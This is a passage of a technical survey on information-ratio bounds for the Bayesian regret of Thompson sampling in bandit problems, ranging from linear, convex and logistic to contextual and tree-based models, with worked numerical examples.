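The agent's choice of action tells it nothing about $A^*$, so all the information comes from the outcome. Averaging the information in $Y_a$ over the actions, and writing each term as an expected divergence, gives

$$g_t = \sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\, D\big(P_t(Y_a \mid A^* = b) \,\|\, P_t(Y_a)\big).$$

These two formulas are Proposition 2 of Russo and Van Roy. One can picture a grid with a row for each action the agent might take and a column for each action that might be optimal. Regret depends only on the diagonal of the grid, whereas information comes from every cell. If rewards lie in an interval of length 1, Pinsker's inequality puts them in the same units:

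$$g_t \ge 2 \sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\, \delta_{ab}^2.$$

### Unrelated actions and full feedback

When nothing is known about how actions relate to each other, the only safe course is to ignore the cells off the diagonal. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$r_t^2 = \Big(\sum_a p_a \delta_{aa}\Big)^2 \le K \sum_a p_a^2\, \delta_{aa}^2 \le K \sum_{a,b} p_a p_b\, \delta_{ab}^2 \le \frac{K}{2}\, g_t.$$

This is Proposition 3: for any bounded rewards, the ratio is at most $K/2$.

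The information ratio comes close to this limit in a bandit with one slightly better arm. Suppose one of $K$ arms succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, the others succeed with probability $\tfrac12$, and each arm is equally likely to be the better one. In the first round the regret is $\epsilon(1 - 1/K)$. For small $\epsilon$ the information gain is about $2\epsilon^2 (1 - 1/K)/K$, because a pull is informative mainly when it hits the better arm, which is unlikely. The ratio is then about $(K-1)/2$. With 1,024 arms, the ratio is about 511.5 and the limit is 512. Changing the policy would not help much. *A Bit Better?* proves that in a problem of this kind with a small enough gap, every policy has a ratio of at least $K/20$ in some round.

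A similar bound holds when a reward has several coordinates, such as speed and cost. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) bounds the squared regret of Thompson sampling by $32 R_{\max}^2 K M$ times the information gained, where $K$ is the number of actions and each of the $M$ coordinates lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The bound is still linear in the number of actions, but with a much larger constant.

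With full feedback, the agent learns what every action would have earned, whichever one it took. An investor who buys one share but sees the prices of all of them is in this position. The divergence in the information formula then depends only on which action is optimal. Call it $D_b$ when that action is $b$, so that $g_t = \sum_b p_b D_b$. Pinsker's inequality followed by Jensen's gives

$$r_t \le \sum_a p_a \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_a} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_a p_a D_a} = \sqrt{\tfrac12\, g_t},$$

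so the ratio is at most $1/2$ for any number of actions (Proposition 4). In the bandit with one better arm, seeing all $K$ rewards multiplies the first-round information by about $K$, and the ratio falls from $(K-1)/2$ to just under $1/2$.

### Linear rewards

Most problems with many actions lie between these extremes. In a linear bandit, each action is a known vector $a$ of $d$ features, and its expected reward is $a^\top \theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector. The information ratio is at most $d/2$, however many actions there are (Proposition 5).

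Number the actions $a_1, \dots, a_K$, write $p_i$ for the posterior probability that $a_i$ is optimal, and put the grid into a matrix with entries

$$M_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}\; \delta_{ij}.$$

The trace of $M$, the sum of its diagonal entries, is $\sum_i p_i \delta_{ii} = r_t$. Its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all its squared entries, is $\|M\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i p_j \delta_{ij}^2 \le g_t/2$. The ratio is therefore bounded by comparing the two:

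$$\Gamma_t = \frac{r_t^2}{g_t} \le \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)^2}{2\, \|M\|_F^2}.$$

For a matrix of rank $k$, the squared trace is at most $k$ times the squared Frobenius norm. Russo and Van Roy prove this with singular values, but a projection gives a shorter proof. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of $M$. Projecting the columns leaves them unchanged, so $M = PM$ and

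$$\mathrm{tr}(M) = \mathrm{tr}(PM) = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} M_{ji} \le \|P\|_F\, \|M\|_F = \sqrt{k}\, \|M\|_F.$$

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and $\|P\|_F^2 = k$ because a projection onto $k$ dimensions has $k$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

It remains to show that $M$ has rank at most $d$. Let $\mu$ be the posterior mean of $\theta$, and $\mu^j$ its mean given that $a_j$ is optimal. By linearity $\delta_{ij} = a_i^\top(\mu^j - \mu)$, so

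$$M_{ij} = \big(\sqrt{p_i}\, a_i\big)^\top \big(\sqrt{p_j}\, (\mu^j - \mu)\big).$$

Each entry of $M$ is an inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, so $M$ is the product of a $K \times d$ matrix and a $d \times K$ matrix. Its rank is therefore at most $d$, which gives $\Gamma_t \le d/2$. Unrelated arms are the special case where each arm has its own feature, so $d = K$ and the bound is again $K/2$.

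Consider a web page with ten settings, each of which can be on or off, for 1,024 possible designs. Code a design as a vector $a$ of ten entries $\pm 1$, and suppose a visitor buys something with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\Delta}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i \theta_i,$$

where each $\theta_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. (The known constant $\tfrac12$ does not matter, since only differences enter $M$.) The best design sells with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}$ and a random first design with probability $\tfrac12$ on average, so $r_1 = \Delta/2$. Across the possible values of $\theta$, the success probability of any design has variance $\Delta^2/40$. For small $\Delta$ the information gain is about twice that, $\Delta^2/20$, and the ratio is

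$$\frac{\Delta^2/4}{\Delta^2/20} = 5 = \frac{d}{2}.$$

The limit for unrelated arms would be 512. The ratio is much smaller here because each visitor provides some evidence about all ten settings, and so about almost every other design. In the grid, the off-diagonal cells that the proof of $K/2$ discards hold nearly all the information. With an entropy of $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ nats, the regret bound for 10,000 visitors is about 590 instead of 5,960.

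### Choosing several components at once

The fourth problem is to fund up to $m$ of $d$ projects. Project $i$ returns $\theta_i$, between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and the reward is the sum of the funded projects' returns, divided by $m$. The agent sees each funded project's return separately (semi-bandit feedback). If the returns of different projects are independent under the agent's beliefs, the information ratio is at most $d/(2m^2)$ (Proposition 6).

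The proof sums over projects instead of actions. Let $q_i$ be the probability that project $i$ belongs to the optimal set, and let $\delta_i$ be the change in its expected return if the agent learned that it belongs. Then $m r_t = \sum_i q_i \delta_i$, and Cauchy-Schwarz over $d$ terms gives $m^2 r_t^2 \le d \sum_i q_i^2 \delta_i^2$. The agent funds project $i$ with probability $q_i$, and when it does, it gains at least $2 q_i \delta_i^2$ nats of information from the project's return. By independence, these gains add, so $g_t \ge 2 \sum_i q_i^2 \delta_i^2$. Dividing the first inequality by the second gives $r_t^2 / g_t \le d/(2m^2)$.

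The problem is also linear in $d$ dimensions, which alone gives a limit of $d/2$. Of the two factors of $m$ by which the limit improves on this, one comes from the richer feedback and the other from the smaller variance of an average of independent returns. Russo and Van Roy extend their results to rewards that are $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian under the agent's predictions, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The factor $\tfrac12$ in each limit then becomes $2\sigma^2$. A variable with a range of 1 has $\sigma \le \tfrac12$, which gives the original limits, but the average of $m$ independent returns has $\sigma^2 \le 1/(4m)$. The linear limit therefore falls to $d/(2m)$ even if the agent sees only the total. With 10 projects out of 100, the limit is 50 from the linear argument alone, 5 with the smaller variance, and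 0.5 when the agent also sees every return.

The limit in Proposition 6 can fail without the independence assumption. Suppose the 100 projects form ten blocks of ten identical projects, and the agent must fund a whole block. Observing ten identical returns gives no more information than observing one, so this is an ordinary bandit with ten arms. Its information ratio can be about 4.5, nine times the limit.

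### Regret bounds and matching lower bounds

Putting each limit into the entropy bound gives the third column of the table. The last column gives, for each kind of problem, a regret that no algorithm can avoid under some prior.

| Problem | Limit on the ratio | Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling | Lower bound for the hardest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ actions, any bounded rewards | $K/2$ | $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K\, H(A^*)\, T}$ | $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{KT}$ |
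| Full feedback | $1/2$ | $\sqrt{\tfrac12 H(A^*)\, T}$ | order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ |
| Linear rewards in $d$ dimensions | $d/2$ | $\sqrt{\tfrac12 d\, H(A^*)\, T}$ | order $\sqrt{d\,T \ln K}$, for actions $\{0,1\}^d$ |
| Up to $m$ of $d$ independent components, each observed | $d/(2m^2)$ | $\tfrac{1}{m}\sqrt{\tfrac12 d\, H(A^*)\, T}$ | order $\sqrt{dT/m}$ |

Russo and Van Roy took the lower bounds from earlier work. The entropy is at most $\ln K$, so in the full-feedback and linear rows the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant, including the logarithmic factor. The lower bound in the last row comes from a problem in which an agent plays $m$ separate bandit games at once, each with $d/m$ arms. The entropy in that problem can be of order $m \ln(d/m)$, so the upper bound can exceed the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(d/m)}$.

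### The lost logarithm

In the first row, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K T \ln K}$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Bubeck and Liu prove a bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$ for Thompson sampling, so the logarithm comes from the analysis. However, their constant is so large that the entropy bound is smaller whenever $H(A^*)$ is below 392 nats. Under a uniform prior, $H(A^*)$ reaches 392 nats only with about $e^{392}$ arms.

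The logarithm appears because the proof applies the largest ratio to every round. In the bandit with one better arm, the ratio starts near $K/2$ and the entropy starts at $\ln K$, so a tighter bound on the ratio could not remove the logarithm. *A Bit Better?* describes two ways to avoid this problem.

One is to measure uncertainty by $S = 2\sum_a \sqrt{p_a}$, which is Tsallis entropy up to a constant, instead of Shannon entropy. $S$ is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ and always positive. Its expected fall in a round, $g^S_t$, gives column $b$ of the grid a weight of $\sqrt{p_b}$ where Shannon entropy gives $p_b$, which counts for more when $p_b$ is small. The diagonal alone then yields $g^S_t \ge \sum_a p_a^{3/2} \delta_{aa}^2$, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

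$$r_t^2 = \Big(\sum_a p_a^{1/4} \cdot p_a^{3/4} \delta_{aa}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_a \sqrt{p_a}\Big)\, g^S_t \le \sqrt{K}\, g^S_t.$$

The new ratio is at most $\sqrt K$ and the total uncertainty is at most $2\sqrt{K}$, so the regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT}$. Under a uniform prior, this improves on the Shannon bound when there are at least 55 arms. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (2019) points out that bounding the ratio closely resembles controlling the stability of mirror descent, a classical algorithm for online optimisation.

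The other way keeps Shannon entropy but lets the ratio vary over time. For Thompson sampling in the bandit where one arm is better by a gap $\epsilon$, *A Bit Better?* shows that the ratio is at most 8 in round $t$ with probability at least $1 - \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{8K/t}$. Bounding the ratio by 8 in the rounds where this holds, and the regret by $\epsilon$ in each of the other rounds, gives a total regret of at most $6\sqrt{2KT}$. The result covers only that family of problems.

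### Convex losses

Researchers have since bounded the ratio in problems whose structure is weaker than linearity. In bandit convex optimisation, the agent chooses a point in a convex region of $d$ dimensions and sees only the loss at that point. The loss function is convex, has values between 0 and 1, and differs between any two points by at most the distance between them. Approximating the region by a grid of at most $(4T)^d$ points adds about $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret. The entropy on this grid is at most $d \ln(4T)$, which is not a problem, but a ratio limit of $K/2$ would be larger than $T$, so a useful bound has to exploit convexity.

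In one dimension, Bubeck, Koren and colleagues (2015), in *Bandit Convex Optimization*, obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, with a variant of Thompson sampling. Bubeck and Eldan (2015), in *Multi-scale exploration of convex functions and bandit convex optimization*, extended this to $d$ dimensions with a bound of order $d^{11} \ln^4(T) \sqrt{T}$, using a different policy. That policy usually plays the point with the lowest expected loss, but with a small probability it plays an exploratory point at which many of the plausible loss functions differ clearly from the average. The hard part of the proof is a geometric argument that a single such point always exists.

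Both results concern worst-case regret against an adversary who may change the loss function every round. A minimax theorem allows the analysis to assume a known prior over the adversary's choices, provided the bound holds for every prior. This argument proves that a good algorithm exists but does not construct one. In *Improved Regret for Zeroth-Order Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimisation*, Lattimore (2020) found a better way to choose exploratory points and reduced the bound to order $d^{2.5}\sqrt{T} \ln T$, from a previous best with a factor of $d^{9.5}$. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm with the same rate, up to logarithms.

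Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, studied ordinary Thompson sampling for a fixed convex loss drawn from a prior. They proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ in one dimension, up to logarithms, but showed that the algorithm can fail catastrophically in many dimensions. For losses of the form $f(x) = \ell(x^\top\theta)$, where the direction $\theta$ is unknown and $\ell$ is convex and never decreases, they proved a bound of order $d^{2.5}\sqrt{T}$ in $d$ dimensions. They also proved that, for general convex losses, the standard information-theoretic method cannot give a bound better than $d^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$, which is already the best known rate.

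Bakhtiari and colleagues guessed that the last condition on $\ell$ was unnecessary. Li proved this in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (September 2026), though with a weaker rate of $d^{4.5}\sqrt{T}$. The proof limits how many loss functions can have minimisers that are uninformative about one another. Thompson sampling only plays minimisers of plausible losses, so if there were many such functions, it would have to try their minimisers one at a time. Li shows that no such collection has more than about $3(d+1)^2$ members, using the same inequality between trace, rank and Frobenius norm as in the linear case. Li presents the result as qualitative. Its constants are so large that, in two dimensions on a region of diameter 1, the bound exceeds $T$ until $T$ is more than $10^{17}$.

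### Logistic rewards

In a logistic bandit, rewards are binary, like the likes and dislikes a recommendation service receives. Action $a$ succeeds with probability $e^{\beta a^\top\theta}/(1 + e^{\beta a^\top\theta})$, where $a$ and $\theta$ have length at most 1. The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply this probability rises as $a$ aligns with $\theta$. Earlier regret bounds grew like $e^\beta$, which is odd because a steep slope makes good and bad actions easier to tell apart.

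Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019), in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*, removed the dependence on $\beta$ by bounding the information ratio. If the possible actions and the possible values of $\theta$ are the same set of unit vectors, the Bayesian regret is at most

$$40\, d\, \sqrt{T \ln\!\Big(3 + \frac{3\sqrt{2T}}{2d}\Big)}.$$

More generally, the bound depends on two features of the problem. One is $\lambda > 0$, a lower bound on the alignment $a^\top \theta$ between each hypothesis $\theta$ and its best action $a$. The other is the fragility dimension $\eta$, the size of the largest set of hypotheses in which each hypothesis's best action succeeds less than half the time under every other hypothesis in the set. The regret bound is then of order $\sqrt{d \max(\eta, d)\, T}/\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors.

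The role of fragility is clearest when $\beta$ is infinite, so that an action succeeds exactly when $a^\top\theta \ge 0$. For a given action, the hypothesis then determines the outcome, so the information the outcome provides about the hypothesis equals the outcome's entropy. That entropy is small only if the agent is nearly sure of the outcome. If the agent is nearly sure to succeed, its regret is small too, but if it is nearly sure to fail, it loses almost a full unit and learns almost nothing. Dong and colleagues prove that the action chosen by Thompson sampling succeeds with probability at least $1/(2\eta)$, which rules out near-certain failure when $\eta$ is small.

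With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, each of which makes a different action succeed and all others fail, the first-round ratio is about 126. The agent can do little but try the actions one by one. Such problems can occur in few dimensions, because for any fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the largest possible $\eta$ grows exponentially with $d$. Dong and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon > 0$, no algorithm can have regret bounded by $f(\lambda)\,p(d)\,T^{1-\epsilon}$ on all such problems, where $f$ is a function and $p$ a polynomial. In a linear bandit, two nearby actions always have similar rewards, but with a steep logistic curve one can succeed and the other fail. The difficulty disappears when $\lambda = 1$, because then $\eta \le d + 1$. Removing actions can also increase $\eta$ and make a problem harder.

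### Bounds that scale with the best action's loss

All the bounds so far grow like $\sqrt{T}$, even if the best action almost never fails. A first-order bound replaces $T$ with $L^*$, the expected total loss of the optimal action over the $T$ rounds. Pinsker's inequality is an obstacle to proving such a bound because it depends only on the size of a change in failure rate. It gives the same value for a change from 0.02 to 0.01 as for one from 0.51 to 0.50, although the first is far easier to detect.

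A sharper inequality is available for losses between 0 and 1. If knowing $A^*$ would lower the expected loss of an action from $q$ to $q - \delta$, the corresponding divergence is at least $\delta^2/(2q)$. In the proof for full feedback, with $q_a$ for the expected loss of action $a$, this gives

$$r_t \le \sum_a p_a \sqrt{2 q_a D_a} \le \sqrt{2\, \Big(\sum_a p_a q_a\Big)\, g_t}.$$

The sum in brackets is the agent's own expected loss in the round. Over all rounds, the agent's losses add up to $L^*$ plus its regret. Adding up the rounds as in the proof of the entropy bound gives $\mathrm{BayesReg} \le \sqrt{2 H(A^*)\,(L^* + \mathrm{BayesReg})}$, which implies

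$$\mathrm{BayesReg} \le \sqrt{2 H(A^*)\, L^*} + 2 H(A^*).$$

With 100 actions equally likely to be the best, 10,000 rounds and a best action that fails 1 per cent of the time, this bound is about 40, while the ordinary full-feedback bound is about 152.

If the agent sees only the outcome of its own action, the same steps give the unweighted sum $\sum_a q_a$ instead of the agent's own loss. That sum includes the losses of bad actions that the agent rarely takes, so it does not shrink as the agent improves. In *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Sellke prove bounds for this harder case that scale with the loss of the best action.

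## Bounds when the entropy of the optimal action is large or infinite

Suppose an agent must choose a direction on a circle. The unknown direction $\theta$ is uniformly distributed, and an action at an angle $\phi$ from $\theta$ has expected reward $\tfrac12 \cos\phi$. The best action is $\theta$, so $H(A^*)$ is infinite and the entropy bound is vacuous. But an agent that knows $\theta$ to within 0.2 radians loses at most 0.01 per round. If the circle is divided into 32 equal arcs, knowing which arc contains $\theta$ gives this precision and takes only $\ln 32 \approx 3.5$ nats of information.

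Researchers have repaired the bound by replacing the entropy of the optimal action with either the information in a coarse description of the true environment or the information that $T$ observations can provide.

### Compressing the hypotheses

Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, took the first route. They partition the hypotheses into cells so that the best action for one hypothesis in a cell is nearly best for every other:

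$$\mu_{\theta'}(a^*_{\theta'}) - \mu_{\theta'}(a^*_{\theta}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta' \text{ in the same cell}.$$

Let $\psi$ be the cell that contains the true hypothesis. If there are $n$ cells, the agent can gain at most $H(\psi) \le \ln n$ nats of information about $\psi$.

Thompson sampling samples exact hypotheses, not cells, so its regret depends on details that $\psi$ leaves out. The proof therefore compares it in each round with an imaginary coarser algorithm, compressed Thompson sampling, which uses at most two representatives from each cell.

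The representatives come from plotting each hypothesis in the cell as a point in the plane. The first coordinate is the reward that the agent currently expects from that hypothesis's best action, and the second is the information that the action's outcome would give about $\psi$. When Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis from this cell, the averages of these two quantities form a point in the convex hull of the plotted points. A path down and to the left from this average leaves the hull through an edge that joins two of the plotted points. A suitably weighted coin flip between those two hypotheses therefore has expected reward and information gain no higher than Thompson sampling's averages.

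The compressed algorithm draws a cell from the posterior, flips the coin and plays the best action for the chosen representative. Its regret $\tilde r_t$ is measured against a representative of the true cell, and its information gain about $\psi$ is $\tilde g_t$. Then

$$r_t \le \tilde r_t + \epsilon, \qquad \tilde g_t \le I_t\big(\psi; (A_t, Y_t)\big).$$

The first inequality holds because a representative of the true cell loses at most $\epsilon$ against the true optimum, and because Thompson sampling earns at least as much as the compressed algorithm. The second follows from the choice of representatives. If $\tilde r_t^2 \le \overline\Gamma\, \tilde g_t$ in every round, the rest of the proof is the same as for the entropy bound, with $\psi$ in place of $A^*$:

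$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline\Gamma\, H(\psi)\, T} + \epsilon T.$$

The agent never runs the compressed algorithm. The algorithm's representatives may change every round with the posterior, but the cells stay fixed, which is enough to apply the chain rule.

On the circle, the information ratio is at most $d/2 = 1$. Over 10,000 rounds, dividing the circle into 32 arcs bounds the regret by 282, of which 186 comes from learning the arc and 96 from the error within it. With 90 arcs, the bound falls to about 224. With a million arcs, the error is negligible, but the bound rises to 372 because the agent has more to learn. An agent that chose directions at random would have a regret of 5,000.

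### Linear bandits and infinite action sets

In the $d$-dimensional linear bandit that Dong and Van Roy study, actions and hypotheses are vectors of length at most 1, the expected reward is $\tfrac12 a^\top\theta$, and rewards lie in an interval of length 1. The argument from trace and rank that gave $d/2$ for ordinary Thompson sampling gives the same limit for the compressed algorithm. Each cell contains the hypotheses whose best actions lie within $2\epsilon$ of one another, and a standard covering argument shows that $(1 + 2/\epsilon)^d$ cells are enough. Setting $\epsilon = d/\sqrt{2T}$ gives

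$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le d \sqrt{T \ln\!\Big(3 + \frac{6\sqrt{2T}}{d}\Big)}.$$

(Dong and Van Roy have 3 instead of 6 before the square root. Their proof appears to confuse the radius of a covering ball with its diameter, and the correction affects only this constant.)

The bound no longer depends on the number of actions. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the error term but adds at most $d \ln 2$ nats to the information, so the cells can be very small. The resulting bound is of order $d\sqrt{T \ln T}$. An earlier analysis based on confidence sets gave $d\sqrt{T} \ln T$, and there is a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

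For finite action sets, compression helps only when the set is enormous. With $d = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the best choice of $\epsilon$ gives a bound of about 1,720. The plain entropy bound is smaller unless more than about $10^{25}$ actions are equally likely to be the best.

Dong and Van Roy also derived a bound for logistic bandits, but it relied on a conjecture that the ratio is at most $d/2$ there too. They supported the conjecture with simulations of randomly generated problems, but it is false in general. If the logistic curve is steep enough, the fragile problem with 1,000 hypotheses and a ratio of about 126 fits into 17 dimensions, where $d/2$ is 8.5. Random problems are unlikely to have that structure.

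The construction of the representatives assumed finite sets, which excludes the circle. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*, removed this assumption by proving that two representatives are enough under any probability distribution. They partition the actions instead of the hypotheses. If expected rewards differ between two actions by at most $L$ times the distance between them, and $n(\epsilon)$ pieces of width at most $\epsilon$ cover the action set, their theorem gives

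$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline\Gamma\, T \ln n(\epsilon)} + L \epsilon T.$$

Smoothness alone does not keep $\overline\Gamma$ small. If actions fill the interval from 0 to 1 and only smoothness connects their rewards, there are about $1/\epsilon$ unrelated pieces, and the bound on the information ratio is about $1/(2\epsilon)$. The best $\epsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, which gives a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. In the linear case, the bound on the ratio does not depend on $\epsilon$, and Gouverneur and colleagues recover the rate $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$.

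### Rate-distortion theory and satisficing

The trade-off between the size of the cells and the information needed to identify one is the subject of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind lossy compression. A compressed photograph needs far less data than the original if small errors are acceptable. The rate-distortion function $\rho(\epsilon)$ is the least information that a description must carry about the truth if its error, or distortion, is to stay within $\epsilon$. Here the distortion is lost reward, and the regret bound becomes

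$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline\Gamma\, \rho(\epsilon)\, T} + \epsilon T \quad \text{for every } \epsilon > 0.$$

On the circle, $n$ arcs have a distortion of about $\pi^2/n^2$, so each halving of the distortion costs about 0.35 nats.

Compression changes only the analysis of Thompson sampling, so the algorithm still searches for the exact optimum, even when the reward lost while searching exceeds the reward gained by finding it. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* modifies the algorithm to search for an action that is good enough, and calls the result satisficing Thompson sampling.

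1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and find its best action.
2. Check whether any action tried in an earlier round comes within $\epsilon$ of that best action under the drawn hypothesis.
3. If so, take the earliest such action. Otherwise, take the best action.

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

The difference is largest in a problem with infinitely many arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling never pulls an arm twice, because under the sampled hypothesis some untried arm always has a higher reward than any arm known to give less than 1. Its expected regret is therefore 1/2 in every round. The satisficing version stays with the first arm whose reward is at least $1 - \epsilon$. If regret $t$ rounds ahead counts with weight $\gamma^t$, Thompson sampling has an expected total discounted regret of $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, while the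 satisficing version with $\epsilon = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$ has at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret is 50 for Thompson sampling and at most 10 for the satisficing version.

The general result allows any target action $\tilde A$, with reward $\tilde R$, in place of $A^*$. For any policy,

$$\text{discounted regret} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R^* - \tilde R]}{1-\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{\overline\Gamma\, H(\tilde A)}{1-\gamma^2}},$$

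where $R^*$ is the reward of the optimal action and $\overline\Gamma$ is a discounted average of the ratio between squared shortfall against $\tilde A$ and information about $\tilde A$. (The entropy is conditional on the agent's own random numbers, which fix the order in which it tries new arms.) In the example, the natural target is the first arm within $\epsilon$ of the maximum. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, its entropy is about 3.25 nats, although there are infinitely many arms.

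In simulations of four problems with 250 actions each, regret per round fell faster in the early rounds under the satisficing version. All four problems were designed to have near-optimal actions that are much easier to find than the best one. But satisficing causes a permanent loss, which in the example averages $\epsilon/2$ per round once the agent has settled on a good enough arm. The right tolerance therefore depends on how long the agent expects to keep acting.

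### Contextual bandits and the lifted ratio

The second approach is to measure information about the hypothesis $\theta$ instead of the optimal action. This can be useful even when $H(A^*)$ is small, for example in contextual bandits. There, the agent observes a context before each choice, such as the features of a website visitor, and the best action $A^*_t$ depends on that context.

When the optimal action $A^*_t$ depends on the context, information about it may be useless in later rounds. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Papini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a high loss, but that loss encodes the best action for the current context. An agent that always takes this action learns much about $A^*_t$ in every round, so its information ratio is low. But if the context is new in every round, this information never helps, and the agent's regret is linear.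 The entropy proof fails because the information gains concern a different variable each round, so no single entropy bounds their sum.

One could instead treat a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every context, as the learning target. But the entropy of the best policy can be as large as the number of contexts times $\ln K$, which is about 2,300 nats for 1,000 unrelated contexts and ten actions. Earlier analyses of this kind also required the contexts to be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

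Neu and colleagues define the lifted information ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{r_t^2}{I_t(\theta; Y_t)},$$

where the regret is measured against the best action for the current context, and the information is conditional on the context and the action taken. Since $\theta$ stays the same, the gains add up to at most $H(\theta)$. If $\rho_t \le \overline\rho$ in every round, the usual proof gives

$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline\rho\, H(\theta)\, T}.$$

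Russo and Van Roy had already used information about $\theta$ for ordinary bandits. The new bound extends this to any sequence of contexts, even if an adversary who does not know $\theta$ chooses each one after seeing the history. For binary losses and $K$ actions, the regret is of order $\sqrt{K\, H(\theta)\, T}$, with no further conditions on the prior or on how $\theta$ determines the losses.

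However, the bound now includes uncertainty that may never affect a decision, such as the customer's ranking of the products in the shop that can display them all. As in ordinary bandits, the smaller information ratio may or may not make up for the larger entropy.

A continuous parameter makes $H(\theta)$ infinite. Neu and colleagues handle this case by covering the parameter space with small balls, assuming that nearby parameters assign similar log-probabilities to every outcome. For logistic bandits with $d$ parameters, their regret bound is of order $\sqrt{dKT}$, up to logarithms, and does not depend on the smallest slope of the logistic curve or on the fragility dimension. However, the bound grows with the number of actions $K$, so it is useless for a continuum of actions.

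### How much $T$ observations can carry

The proof does not actually need $H(\theta)$. It needs only the total information that the agent's observations provide about $\theta$, so

$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le \sqrt{\overline\rho\; I(\theta; Z_1, \dots, Z_T)\; T}.$$

This total can be finite when $H(\theta)$ is infinite, because noisy observations never determine a continuous parameter exactly. For example, if $\theta$ is a single number with a normal prior of variance $s^2$, and each observation adds normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $T$ observations give $\tfrac12 \ln(1 + T s^2/\sigma^2)$ nats of information about $\theta$. When $s = \sigma$, this is 4.6 nats after 10,000 observations and 6.9 after a million.

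Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a much richer model in *BFTS*. They designed their algorithm for health apps, which must decide when and how to prompt a user. It predicts each action's reward with a sum of $m$ regression trees. A regression tree sorts users into groups by yes-or-no questions about their features and predicts a constant, the leaf value, for each group. A hypothesis therefore has a discrete part, the questions, and a continuous part, the leaf values.

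Their proof bounds the two parts separately. The prior and the data treat the $K$ actions independently, so the total information is a sum over actions. For each action, the chain rule splits the information into what the data reveal about the questions and what they reveal about the leaf values once the questions are known. The first part is at most the prior entropy of the questions, which is of order $m \ln(p N)$ for $p$ features and $N$ possible thresholds, because the prior strongly favours shallow trees. Given the questions, the model is linear in the leaf values, so the second part grows only like $m \ln T$, as in the example with one number. The total is at most $K m \Psi_T$, where $\Psi_T$ is the sum of two such logarithms with constant weights. For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lifted ratio is at most $2\sigma^2 K$, and hence

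$$\mathrm{BayesReg}(T) \le K \sigma \sqrt{2\, m\, \Psi_T\, T}.$$

The bound grows at a good rate, but its numerical value is large. With two actions and the experiments' settings of 100 trees per action and 10,000 rounds, it is about $0.28\,\sigma\sqrt{\Psi_T}$ per round. Under the prior, the mean reward of an action has a standard deviation of 0.25, so choosing at random would lose about 0.14 per round. The bound improves on random choice only if $\sigma\sqrt{\Psi_T}$ is below 0.5.

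The theorem also requires exact posterior samples, which nobody can compute for this model. The implemented algorithm approximates them by a random search over trees and reuses a batch of samples for many rounds. It had the best average rank across nine benchmark datasets, but the regret bound does not cover it.

### The cost of a diffuse prior

An agent that knows very little may start with a very wide prior. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, worked out what this costs when rewards are $a^\top\theta$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prior on $\theta$ is normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and actions have length at most $r$. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)$, the sum of the prior variances of the coordinates, measures how diffuse the prior is. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a 2020 information-theoretic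 analysis and the new result give

$$d\sqrt{T\,\big(\sigma^2 + r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)\big)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma d \sqrt{T} + d\, r \sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}.$$

The width of the prior multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ in the older bound, whereas in the new one it adds a one-off term that Zhu and colleagues call burn-in. With ten dimensions, $r = \sigma = 1$, a prior standard deviation of 10 for each coordinate and a million rounds, the older expression is about 316,000, while the new one is 10,000 plus a burn-in of 316.

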